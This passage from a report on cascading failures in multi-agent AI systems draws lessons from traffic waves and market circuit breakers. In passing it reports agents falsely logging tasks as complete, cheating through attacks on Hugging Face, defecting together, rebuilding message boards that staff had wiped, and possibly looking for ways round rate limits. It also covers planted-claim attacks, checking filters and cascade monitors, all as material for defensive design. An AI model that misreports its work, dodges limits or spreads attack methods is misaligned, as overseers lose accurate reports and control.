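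*Agents of Chaos* also found that agents sometimes reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. Such false reports complicate the timing test. If an agent logs a failed job as a success at noon, an investigator may date the failure to the moment when a later agent noticed it, and blame the wrong agent. Dating failures from the state of the system is safer than relying on agents' reports.

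In controlled work, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass from agent to agent and, according to Anderson, found the risks easy to mitigate at present. Anderson adds that this might be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. An experimenter has to guess which ideas would arise and catch on in a real group, and a poor guess would make the agents look more resistant than they are. Anderson also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), who studied ideas that spread through subliminal associations. These would be much harder to filter out because no single message looks suspicious.

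The Papadopoulos result is consistent with the Hugging Face incident. The agents in that incident had their own strong reasons to cheat, and they got a working method as well as an idea from the messages. An idea should be easier to stop when it offers agents nothing they want.

The table gives the likeliest diagnosis for each case, and the evidence that would confirm or overturn it.

| Case | Diagnosis | Evidence that would settle it |
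|---|---|---|
| Identical story titles | Common cause | Whether agents in different runs shared any files |
| Simultaneous defection | Probably common cause | Whether one agent had proposed it in a message |
| Starting message boards | Common cause | Whether a model without the same training does it too |
| Using the main board | Spread, among agents that a common cause had brought there | What each agent had read before its first post |
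| Learning how to attack Hugging Face | Spread | How many agents find a method alone |
| Willingness to attack | Undecided, with spread in a few individual cases | Agents restarted with an empty board |
| Agents stopping on 12 July | Common cause | A record of what ended the runs |
| Unsafe practices in *Agents of Chaos* | Spread reported, frequency unknown | The same agents and researchers, without messages between agents |

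## Making each agent absorb disturbances

When a failure spreads from agent to agent, the most direct remedy is to change how agents respond, so that each passes on a smaller disturbance than it receives. Not every agent has to change, because one with a very low gain can offset many whose gains are slightly above 1, as a single car does in the best-measured example.

### One controlled car on a circular track

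Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260 m track. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to close any gap ahead, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. One car could control its own speed while a person steered. Each run began with all the cars under ordinary human control, and that car changed its driving only after a wave had formed.

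The best-performing rule was to drive at a fixed speed close to the traffic's average speed, unless the gap ahead became too short. If the controlled car was not closing on the car ahead, it held its target speed at any gap above 6 m. Below 6 m it shifted towards the other car's speed, and at 4.5 m it stopped. When it was closing at 3 m/s, it began to slow down at a gap of 15 m.

Suppose the car ahead alternates between 9.5 and 5.5 m/s, spending five seconds at each speed. The controlled car holds the average, 7.5 m/s, so the gap grows by 10 m and then shrinks by 10 m. As long as the gap never becomes short enough to make the controlled car brake, the driver behind follows a car moving at a steady speed, and the controlled car's gain for this wave is zero.

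The table compares traffic during the first wave with the best interval under control.

| Method | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a target speed from an observer | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver, with a target speed from an observer | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| Automatic, with the car estimating the average itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

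In the best interval of the first run, which lasted only 55 seconds, the standard deviation of speed fell from 3.31 to 0.64 m/s, fuel use from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km, and hard braking from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre. Over the whole time the controller was on, fuel use averaged about 16.5 litres per 100 km, a third less than during the wave. The evidence that the controller improved flow is weaker, because flow was slightly higher still after the researchers switched it off.

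Each method was tested only once, so the best evidence that the car caused the improvement is that the waves returned when it was driven normally again. In the second run, hard braking fell from 9.50 to 2.27 events per kilometre, then rose to 9.43 after the trained driver resumed ordinary driving.

The target speed also had to be right. In the first run, raising it from 7.5 to 8 m/s made the controlled car go faster than the traffic, so it had to brake, and a wave returned. The third method needed no observer because it averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It removed the original wave, but another formed and also had to be damped.

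### A hundred cars on a motorway

On a circular track, the controlled car meets the same wave repeatedly, and no car can overtake. In 2022 the CIRCLES project tried the idea on the I-24 motorway near Nashville, with 100 controlled cars among ordinary traffic. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) describes cruise controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper says the team reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use.

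*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller test within the same experiment. One car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the speed differences between vehicles and the swings in speed over time, as measured by the I-24 MOTION cameras.

The whole fleet's effect is harder to determine. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the project's goal as improving energy efficiency by at least 10%. Korbmacher and colleagues report that the learned controller improved flow and reduced waves, but they do not say by how much.

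Traffic also varies from day to day with demand, weather and crashes. Suppose fuel use per kilometre typically varies by 8% between ordinary mornings. The averages for five test mornings and five ordinary ones would then typically differ by about 5% through chance alone. A real improvement of 10% would be only twice that, and one of 3% would be indistinguishable from chance. A convincing test would switch the controllers on and off at random over many mornings, or compare the traffic just ahead of each controlled car with the traffic just behind it. Until such a test gives a clear result, the circular-track experiment remains better evidence of cause and effect than the fleet test, even though it is less like a real road.

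### Automated followers that amplified disturbances

Automation alone does not make a car absorb disturbances. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) reported the tests mentioned earlier, which found seven commercial cruise controls unstable at every setting. They drove 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles and fitted a rule to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest gap settings.

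They then had seven cars of one model follow a leader at 50 mph, using the shortest setting. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last slowed by 25 mph, and its cruise control handed the car back to the driver. That is an average gain of about 1.23 per car. (The 19 mph in Korbmacher and colleagues' review, which gave the earlier figure of 1.18, seems to be the increase alone, since a slowdown of 19 mph would have left the last car at 31 mph, above the 25 mph at which its system switches off.)

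In the fitted results, this model's target speed changed by 1.22 m/s per metre of gap at the shortest setting, but the stability condition for cars that respond to both gap and relative speed allowed at most 0.36. At the longest setting, the change fell to 0.49, but the limit also fell, to 0.18, because the car responded only half as strongly to relative speed. The longer gap therefore slowed the growth of disturbances without stopping it. If the car had kept its stronger response to relative speed, a time gap of about 2.5 seconds would have met the condition, ignoring delays.

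The rule fitted to one follower also underestimated the slowdown, predicting that the last car would slow to just under 34 mph when it actually dropped below 25 mph. A failed single-agent test is therefore a clear warning to a designer, but it may underestimate how severe the failure will be.

Gunter and colleagues caution that these systems might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, but they left that comparison for later work. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars respond slowly.

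### More headroom

Longer gaps between cars reduce the number a lane can carry. Suppose cars travel at 100 km/h, and each takes up 7 m, including the gap it keeps when stopped. With a time gap of 1.25 seconds, a lane can carry about 2,400 cars an hour. Drivers who take a second to adjust their speed need a gap of 2 seconds for stability, which reduces the lane's capacity to about 1,600 cars an hour.

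Less capacity is lost if only a few drivers keep a large gap. By the condition for mixed traffic, one driver in nine with a 4-second gap is enough to stabilise the other eight at 1.25 seconds. The lane then carries about 2,000 cars an hour, a loss of 17% of capacity instead of a third. However, Stern and colleagues warn that a large gap on a motorway encourages other drivers to change lanes into it, which can start new waves.

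The counterpart among AI agents is spare capacity, meaning machines that are normally idle and enough time before a deadline to redo doubtful work instead of passing it on. The group must pay for machines and set aside time that it seldom uses. Arithmetic like that in the ten-server example supports using spare capacity to prevent overload, but the idea that it also makes language-model agents pass on fewer errors rests on analogy.

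### A gentler response

A driver can make the line more stable by responding more gently, changing the target speed less for each metre of gap. Taking longer to reach the target speed is also gentler, but it makes the line less stable, which is the problem with the comfortable cruise controls. Changing the target speed less does require room, because the gap varies further from its normal length.

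A rate limit plays the same role among AI agents as the controlled car does on the track. Suppose a group of agents submits 150 jobs a minute for two minutes, then 50 a minute for two minutes. A limiter that releases 100 a minute gives the next service a steady load. The queue peaks at 100 jobs, and the longest wait is a minute. Like the car's target speed, the limit has to be close to the average. A limit of 140 lets most of the burst through, and with a limit of 90 the queue never clears if the pattern repeats.

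A limiter that refuses jobs instead of queueing them can cause a new burst. If it turns away 1,000 agents at once and they all retry after 10 seconds, the next service receives all 1,000 requests at once. If each agent instead waits a random time between 0 and 20 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second, and the average wait is still 10 seconds. Random waiting spreads requests out but does not reduce their number, so agents also need a cap on retries.

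In Anthropic's shared-queue experiment, a limit of one submission every 10 seconds would have cut the peak rate of 30 a second by a factor of 300 if the agents had obeyed it. They might not have, because a language-model agent can look for a way round a limit. The case for rate limits and random waits among such agents rests on this arithmetic and on analogy, so a designer should test whether the agents obey them.

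### Information from further ahead

A driver who watches only the car ahead learns of a slowdown farther up the road after every driver in between has reacted and changed it. Some experimental cruise controls let cars exchange their speeds and planned manoeuvres by radio. Korbmacher and colleagues find broad agreement that this improves stability. In a 2014 test with four cars, the ordinary systems were unstable and the communicating ones were stable. An earlier test cut the time gap between cars to 0.6 seconds, from the usual 1.1 to 2.2 seconds, so information can partly replace the headroom that a longer gap provides.

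A 2019 study found a substantial improvement even when each car communicated only with the one directly in front, presumably because a radio message arrives before a change in speed becomes visible. CIRCLES added estimates of traffic further ahead to the cars' cruise control. Widespread use of communicating cars, however, would require substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation.

An AI agent can pass on less of an error by reading the original evidence as well as its neighbour's summary. Suppose three agents in a row each pass on 90% of an error, so that 73% of it reaches the end. If each agent instead gives equal weight to the summary and the original document, it passes on 45%, and only 9% reaches the end. However, the agents have to read more, and they are more exposed to common-cause failure because they all rely on the same document.

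The evidence from language-model agents is indirect, because Yu and colleagues planted no errors in the runs where they gave one agent retrieved documents. A direct test would plant the same error in a summary and compare runs where the next agent has the original document with runs where it doesn't.

### Less delay

Reacting sooner also helps, but commercial cruise controls can be slower than people. Tests in Sweden in 2020, which Korbmacher and colleagues review, found reaction times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for human drivers. Part of a sensor's delay comes from smoothing noisy readings. Without smoothing, the car would react sooner, but it would also react to the noise.

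For AI agents, less delay means correcting an error before others build on it. Xie and colleagues made corrections at different steps of a group's work and counted how many rounds of false material had built up by then. The average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Later corrections therefore had more to clean up, but these figures do not show that they were less likely to succeed, because the count would rise with time even if every correction worked. A hasty correction, however, may itself be wrong and spread in the same way.

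### Checking claims before passing them on

Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between agents and checks each message, so that it can be corrected before another agent reads it. The filter doesn't change the agents or their connections. Of the measures in this section, it has the most direct evidence from language-model agents.

The filter keeps a record of every claim, including who made it, when, and which other claims support or contradict it. Only claims that the filter has confirmed count as trusted. Suppose a researcher agent writes: "The sales file has moved to a new server. It covers 2025 and has 48,000 rows." The filter handles the message in four steps:

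1. A language model splits the message into separate claims, in this case three.
2. A small model compares each claim with the confirmed ones. If the record already confirms that the file covers 2025, that claim passes. If the record contains a different location for the file, the claim about the server fails. The number of rows is uncertain because the record neither supports nor contradicts it.
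3. What happens to uncertain claims depends on the filter's mode. In Speed mode, the filter forwards them with a warning label. In Balanced mode, it checks them only if they come from a hub, such as an agent that summarises or decides for the others. In Strict mode, it checks them all, by looking for evidence in a knowledge base and asking a language model to judge. Claims that it still cannot settle go forward with a label.
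4. If any claim is contradicted, the filter holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the contradicted claim and releases the rest.

Step 4 was essential. When the researchers removed the blocking and returning of messages in Strict mode, the false claim stayed out of the final product in only 3% of runs, hardly better than the 2% with no filter at all. The filter still detected problems and used almost 35,000 tokens per run, but the detection had little effect on what the other agents did. Checking whole messages instead of splitting them kept the claim out in 40% of runs, with large differences between runs.

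### How well the filter worked

Xie and colleagues tested the filter in the MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph frameworks. They used the same three forms of false claim as in their attacks: the claim alone, the claim with a reference to authority, and the claim presented as an urgent security fix. They also adapted three existing methods for comparison. In self-review, each agent checks its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether work passes between agents along permitted routes.

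| Method | Final product free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Filter, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Filter, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

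The costs are averages over the runs that ended with a usable product free of the claim. AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the claim out of most products, but usually by disrupting the work so much that it produced nothing usable. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since a control-flow guard is designed to catch wrong routes, not false statements sent along permitted ones.

Xie and colleagues report preventing final adoption in at least 89% of runs across operating modes. The 89% is the average for Speed mode, and some conditions were much worse. In LangGraph, Speed mode kept out only 58% of the claims that cited an authority, and each of the three modes kept out 77% of the false security fixes, so extra checking made no difference for those fixes.

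The averages also include bare claims, most of which would not have reached the final product even without a filter. For the two more persuasive forms alone, the success rates are 86%, 90% and 93%, compared with only about 2% of runs that ended free of the claim without a filter.

The claim also spread less to the other agents, but the filter may have only slowed it. In AutoGen, Speed mode cut the fitted transmission rate from 0.26 to 0.05, while the fitted correction rate was zero. Under Xie and colleagues' early-growth heuristic, adoption would still grow by about 15% a round at first, doubling roughly every five rounds. These runs were short, so a designer whose agents will work together for days should test the filter over a similar period.

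The test conditions also favoured the filter, because the researchers built the knowledge base themselves and the tasks had answers that it could help to check. When agents discuss something new, a filter has much less information to check their claims against, and most of those claims will be uncertain.

### When checking does harm

A filter that blocks false claims can also block true corrections. Suppose the record contains a confirmed price, and the price then changes. An agent that reports the new price contradicts the record, so the filter sends the message back and cites the old price as evidence. If the agent keeps reporting the new price, the filter eventually deletes the correction.

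Xie and colleagues do not report how often the filter blocked true claims. The high share of usable products suggests that such blocking did not often ruin the work, but the planted errors were in messages, not in the confirmed record. A designer can test whether the filter blocks corrections by putting a false claim in the record and counting how many true corrections get through. Two possible safeguards are to give confirmed claims an expiry date and to recheck the record before returning a message that contradicts it with new evidence.

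A checker built on the same model as the agents may also share their mistakes, like the three copies of one model that miss the same false claims. Self-review, where the agent is its own checker, is the extreme case. In every framework, it blocked at most 19% of claims in the two persuasive forms. But self-review also lacked the filter's record and outside evidence, so shared beliefs can't be the only reason it did poorly.

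In a separate test of claim checking, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 20.5% of unsupported claims, compared with 2.3% for the small specialised model that the filter uses for its first comparison. However, the small model also missed some supported claims. The reported percentages fit a sample of 52 claims, only eight of them supported, in which case the model recognised just four of the eight. GPT-4o-mini still splits the messages and judges the evidence in later steps, so its errors can still affect the filter.

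Finally, checking takes time and tokens. Runs without any defence took about 41 seconds and 7,400 tokens on average. The filter needed around three times as many tokens in Speed mode and eight times as many in Strict, though the comparison is rough because the average without a defence covers all runs. A group working on one task at a time would fall from about 87 tasks an hour to 24 in Speed mode and 17 in Strict. Moving from Speed to Strict gains about five usable results per hundred runs, and each extra result takes roughly 700,000 more tokens. That may be worthwhile for agents that transfer money, but probably not for agents that draft summaries.

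More checking did not improve results on all tasks. On general-knowledge questions, Speed mode kept the claim out of 93% of products and Strict mode kept it out of 89%, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

Every message also has to pass through the filter. If the filter slows down under load, agents may resend messages and lengthen the queue, and agents that wait will act on older information. In a group whose agents react to one another, adding a filter may therefore lower the gain, which helps stability, but lengthen the delay, which harms it. Xie and colleagues suggest moving some of the checking off the main path. That would restore speed, but errors found there would already have reached other agents.

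## Choosing connections and stopping a cascade under way

The message filter leaves the connections between agents unchanged. A designer who can also choose the connections can limit how many agents an error reaches before anything checks it. But removing a link also blocks the corrections and useful facts it would have carried.

### Four ways to connect agents

The table compares four common arrangements. A hub is an agent whose output reaches many others, such as a supervisor that gives workers their tasks.

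| Arrangement | What happens to an error | What happens to useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Moves one agent at a time, and any agent on the way can stop it | Loses detail at each retelling, and later agents can't correct earlier ones |
| Hub with workers | Has to get past the hub if it starts at a worker, but reaches everyone at once if it starts at the hub | The hub can compare the workers' answers, but workers learn only what it passes on |
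| Full mesh | Can reach everyone in one step | A correction can too, but every agent has to read every message |
| Separated groups | Tends to stay in the group where it started | Moves freely within a group, and slowly or in summary between groups |

Xie and colleagues tracked how their outdated notice spread from agent to agent in chains, hubs and meshes. In the chains, the share of agents that had adopted it rose in stages. In the hubs, the share jumped once the central agent had adopted the notice, and in the meshes nearly every agent had adopted it within three steps. The groups had only three or four agents, so every agent in the chains had adopted it soon afterwards. The same spread through a chain of 50 agents would leave much more time to intervene.

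Separating agents into groups helps contain errors if something checks the messages that pass between groups. Suppose 20 agents work in four groups of five, and an error that enters a group reaches all five members. If the checks let an error into each of the other groups one time in ten, it reaches an average of 6.5 agents instead of 20, ignoring further spread from those groups. But the checks also slow down corrections, and errors in a file that all four groups read would bypass them.

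### Errors at the hub and errors at a worker

Xie and colleagues planted an error either at the hub or at one worker in CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a hub. The error reached 100% of the agents in both frameworks when it started at the hub, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started at a worker. One agent in a group of four is 25%, so either the chosen worker often failed to adopt the error or the count excluded that worker.

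If an error is equally likely to start at any of four agents, one hub and three workers, then by these figures it reaches an average of 32% of the group in LangGraph and 37% in CrewAI. Errors that start at the hub account for over two thirds of each average, so a designer with limited capacity for checking should check the hub first.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) seem to judge central control more favourably in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They compared six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. In each system, they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions to cause subtle mistakes or by altering the messages it sent. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents communicate as equals, and 23.7% in linear systems.

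The two results are compatible because the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was always a subordinate (a debater or a solver). This corresponds to an error at a worker, which Xie and colleagues also found to spread little. When Huang and colleagues made higher-level agents faulty instead, the damage was greater. In the programming tasks, the system MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. The system Camel scored 25.3 when the agent that gives instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent that follows them was faulty. Neither is one of their hierarchical systems, so they did not test what happens when the judge at the top of a hierarchy is wrong.

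They attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the top agent seeing several answers to the same problem. A supervisor that gives each worker a different part of the job has no answers to compare, so it should be less able to spot a mistake. A designer should therefore have several agents do the same work, which a hierarchy alone does not ensure.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison included only two systems of each type, so differences in their instructions could explain part of it. The paper's conclusion also gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two kinds of fault, which would make them about as vulnerable as the flat ones. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models.

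Linear systems can recover much of the performance they lose to a faulty agent if the other agents are allowed to object. In a three-agent programming chain, faulty instructions cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Telling every agent to challenge what it receives and adding an inspector to correct messages between agents raised the score to 75.0. These additions did no harm when no agent was faulty, and the chain scored 76.8.

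### What a central checker does for the final result

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups under a central coordinator. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the number of tokens in the records, rather than how often tasks fail. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

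The independent agents behind the 17.2 figure never exchanged messages, so it does not measure a cascade between agents either. A final program joined their answers without comparing them, and an individual agent's mistake reached the result because nothing checked it. The figure therefore supports having a checker more than it supports having fewer links.

Whether a coordinator improves the result depends on the task. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and a matched limit on computing work. In financial analysis, which divides easily into separate searches, a single agent failed 65% of the time and a coordinated group 37%. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent failed 43% of the time, a coordinated group 72% and independent agents 83%. The coordinated group had assigned one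 agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. A designer should therefore run one agent on the task before building a group, because extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models date from 2025, and the exact percentage may have changed.

### How many links

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate both the benefit and the danger of adding links between agents. To calculate the benefit, they assume that each agent is right 65% of the time on its own and then takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. With two neighbours, an agent is right 72% of the time, and it needs 16 neighbours to reach 90%.

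The danger depends on how many agents each adopter of a false claim converts before someone corrects it. That number is

$$R = q\,\tau\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours, $\tau$ is the average number of times an adopter exposes each neighbour to the claim, and $q$ is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. Like the spectral radius, $R$ has to be below 1 for the error to die out. With $\tau = 0.12$ and $q = 1/3$, 16 neighbours give 0.64 and 25 give exactly 1, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If $q$ is 2/3, even 16 neighbours give 1.28, and no number of links is both accurate enough and safe. The designer then has to make agents harder to persuade, which in this example means bringing $q$ below 0.52.

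The boundary is less sharp in small networks, where a large cascade is unlikely but still possible when $R$ is below 1. In simulations with 32 agents and $q = 1/3$, at least seven agents adopted the claim in 4.6% of runs when $R$ was 0.64, and in 19.6% when it was 1.2.

The calculation assumes that neighbours make independent mistakes. If all the agents are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, sixteen extra opinions leave the accuracy at 65% but still add sixteen routes for an error to spread.

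The effect of adding links also depends on how agents send messages. If an agent broadcasts everything it writes, each new link exposes another agent to all of it. If an agent can send only a fixed number of messages, for example because it answers only ten questions an hour, extra links mean fewer messages per link and $R$ stays the same. A comparison of topologies is hard to interpret unless it reports which case applied.

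Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on the model grok-4.3. One agent started with a false claim, and the average number of neighbours that adopted it was 0.67 when the agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. These results add little to the theory, because the prompts stated how reliable each source was and the model followed those ratings in all 420 decisions. The false report had the higher rating for two of the six agents, so on average a third of the neighbours adopted it, however many there were.

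A 2025 study by Shen and colleagues offers better evidence for moderation. They planted correct and incorrect outputs in real groups of agents and, according to Niu and colleagues, found that moderately sparse connections can suppress errors while keeping useful information.

The position of a link can matter as much as the number of links. *When Messages Go Wrong* compared flat, sequential and hierarchical arrangements when messages failed. The flat arrangement had an additional path, which prevented many failures if it already held the information that later agents needed. If the fault occurred before the information reached that path, the gain was less than 0.7%. For example, a researcher agent might send its notes to both an analyst and a writer. If the message to the analyst is lost, the writer can still work from the notes, but if the researcher never received the source document, neither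 agent gets the information. Even with the additional path, the main remaining risk was semantic faults, in which a message arrives with the wrong content.

### What to watch while agents are running

No arrangement of connections stops every cascade, so a designer also needs a way to detect one. The warning sign is a mistake spreading to more and more agents. A single agent's mistake is a poor signal because many such mistakes die out.

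*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built on this idea. After every turn, the monitor estimates how much each agent's activity helps to predict what each other agent does next, separately for messages, shared memory, tools and program execution. It then combines the results into one table of influence, like the earlier table of gains, and calculates the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence in it.

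The monitor raises a first alert when the combined strength of the two patterns, the strength of the stronger one, and the ratio of the weaker to the stronger all rise. For example, if the stronger pattern goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and the weaker one from 0.24 to 0.60, the total rises from 0.84 to 1.40 and the ratio from 0.40 to 0.75. The total can also rise in a busy but healthy group. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, a lasting rise in the ratio distinguishes a cascade, because it means that separate streams of activity are becoming tied together.

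The monitor confirms the alert if it finds a route through the network on which every link is strong. Otherwise, it waits four turns in this example and confirms the cascade if the alert held for at least half of them. The published rule also requires an abrupt change in the ratio or a spread across channels. However, any rise in the ratio satisfies the printed formula for an abrupt change, so the formula adds nothing to the first alert. A designer should check the released code before relying on the formulas.

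On groups built with the AutoGen framework, the monitor caught 87% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best competing method that works during a run caught 65%, and a language model that reviewed the full record afterwards caught 71%. The monitor caught 79% of attacks within five turns, compared with 52% for the best competitor. Across all the tests, it caught 79% of attacks when it watched all four channels, but only 61% when it watched messages alone. A company that records only its agents' messages would therefore miss many cascades that travel through files and tools.

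A false-alarm rate of 5% is high if cascades are rare. In 1,000 runs that include ten cascades, the monitor would detect about nine and raise about 50 false alarms. The first automatic response should therefore be easy to undo, such as holding outgoing payments for a minute, and a full halt should follow only if the signs persist.

The monitor is also better at detecting a cascade than at identifying the agents responsible. It identified the agent where the cascade began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the test, but it identified all three of that agent, the main amplifier and the main go-between in only 33% to 51%. Isolating only the agents it identifies would therefore often leave a responsible agent running. Every cascade in the tests came from a deliberate attack, so the monitor's performance on ordinary mistakes is unknown.

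### How quickly a response has to come

In the timing test by Xie and colleagues, delaying a correction from step 2 to step 6 nearly quadrupled the false material that had built up. Both corrections went to the architect agent, so a change of role does not explain the difference.

Detection within five turns may also be too late in a mesh, where the planted notice reached nearly everyone in three steps, though a turn in one study may not equal a step in the other. People are slower still. If agents exchange messages every ten seconds and an engineer needs five minutes to read an alert and decide what to do, the agents complete 30 exchanges in that time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a failure can cascade through a system faster than a human can intervene, and recommends a shift towards automatic limits.

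### Circuit breakers in financial markets

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. Stock markets have used them the longest. In June 2010, after that year's flash crash, US regulators tightened theirs by adding a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes.

In 2013 a system called limit up–limit down began to replace that rule. It blocks trades in a share at prices more than a set percentage above or below its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% during most of the day. If the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Under separate rules for the whole market, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes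 if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

Some evidence suggests that halts calm trading. In the flash crash, the price of the E-mini stopped falling after a five-second pause. The 7% limit halted the US market on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But the index still closed down 9.5% on one of those days and 12% on another, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

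A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a halt may trade earlier for fear of being locked out. Their selling then pushes the price towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Each time, it fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day. The rule was not the only cause, since bad economic news was also driving prices down, but the limits were so close together that sellers had a strong reason to hurry.

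Designers of AI systems can copy limit up–limit down by blocking the most extreme actions before stopping everything. They should also leave more room between limits than China did. It is unclear whether language-model agents would rush as traders do, but an agent that can see its group is close to a spending limit might place all its remaining orders at once. A designer could test this by telling half the agents about the limit and comparing the two halves' order rates as spending nears it.

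### What a halt needs for AI agents

A market halt mainly pauses trading while people think. AI agents that resume with the same false claim in memory will continue as before, so a halt for them needs three parts. The support for each part comes more from reasoning and the failures already described than from trials of complete halts.

Isolating an agent takes more than stopping its program, because its messages may still be waiting in queues and its false claims may be in shared files. Operators also have to hold those messages, make the files read-only, and withdraw the agent's passwords and access to tools. They should save the records too, since investigators will need them to tell whether the failures were a cascade or had a common cause.

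The agents have to go back to a state saved before the error entered, which may be much earlier than the alarm. Suppose the system saves its state every ten minutes, an error enters at 10:07 and the alarm sounds at 10:31. The copies from 10:10, 10:20 and 10:30 may all contain the error, so the agents should go back to the one from 10:00. That also discards any good work done in the 31 minutes before the alarm. Restoring a saved state doesn't recall emails or reverse payments, so somebody has to list what the agents did outside the system and repair it separately.

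Restoring agents to a clean state does not remove a cause they share. When OpenAI's staff wiped the agents' first message board, agents built new ones soon after the test resumed. If the error came from an outdated instruction or a faulty source, the designer has to correct that instruction or source before restarting anything.

**Staged restart.** Work piles up during a halt. If a group normally receives 600 jobs a minute and can handle 750, a 15-minute halt leaves a backlog of 9,000 jobs, which takes an hour to clear. If waiting clients resend their requests, the backlog may never clear, as in the service that stayed overloaded after a brief spike. It is safer to restart the agents that supply others first, test them on a few tasks with known answers, and then reconnect the agents that read their output a few at a time, while holding back new work.

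Halting an agent also disturbs whatever depends on it. In the group of ten servers running at 85% of capacity, the others can cover for one halted server but not for two. A circuit breaker that ignores capacity could therefore cause a second cascade while stopping the first. A language-model agent whose input fails to arrive may also make up a plausible substitute. Dependent agents should receive an explicit notice of the halt, along with the last confirmed value and its age, and their instructions should specify which work to postpone. A designer can test this by halting a healthy agent and watching what the others do.

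Topology also determines how much work stops when part of the system is halted. If participants are split into four separate groups, one group can be halted while the other three keep working. Halting a hub stops every participant that depends on it, so the hub needs a tested replacement, preferably one that has not been reading the same messages.

### Networks that nobody controls as a whole

The discussion so far has assumed that one designer can see every agent and stop any of them. No one can do this when agents from different companies deal with one another. Suppose a supplier's agent raises a price by mistake, and a retailer's agent raises its own prices in response. The supplier's agent then treats the retailer's higher prices as evidence of strong demand and raises its price again. Each company sees its own agent responding normally to the market. The escalation is visible only in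 the exchanges between the two agents, and neither company records all of them.

In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent networks by how much common authority exists.

| Setting | Who governs | What that means for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It can stop the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | Each can stop its own agents, and the rules must provide for anything wider |
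| Open environments | No central authority governs the public infrastructure that agents use | A company can disconnect its own agents, but nobody can stop the rest |

Some controls prevent a failure, and others limit its consequences once it has begun. Both kinds rely on basic infrastructure such as agent identities, logs and shared records. Without reliable agent identities, a company that receives a thousand strange orders can't tell whether they came from one faulty agent or a thousand separate customers, or whom to call.

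Participants in a federated setting can agree on these things in advance. Market-wide trading halts work because competing exchanges stop together under common rules. If only one exchange stopped, sellers could move to another. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly require members to give each agent a permanent identifier, share records of their dealings, and obey a halt signal from the operator. Members would need to decide beforehand who may send the signal and who pays for the interrupted work, since a company whose agents are profiting from the disturbance has little reason to stop them.

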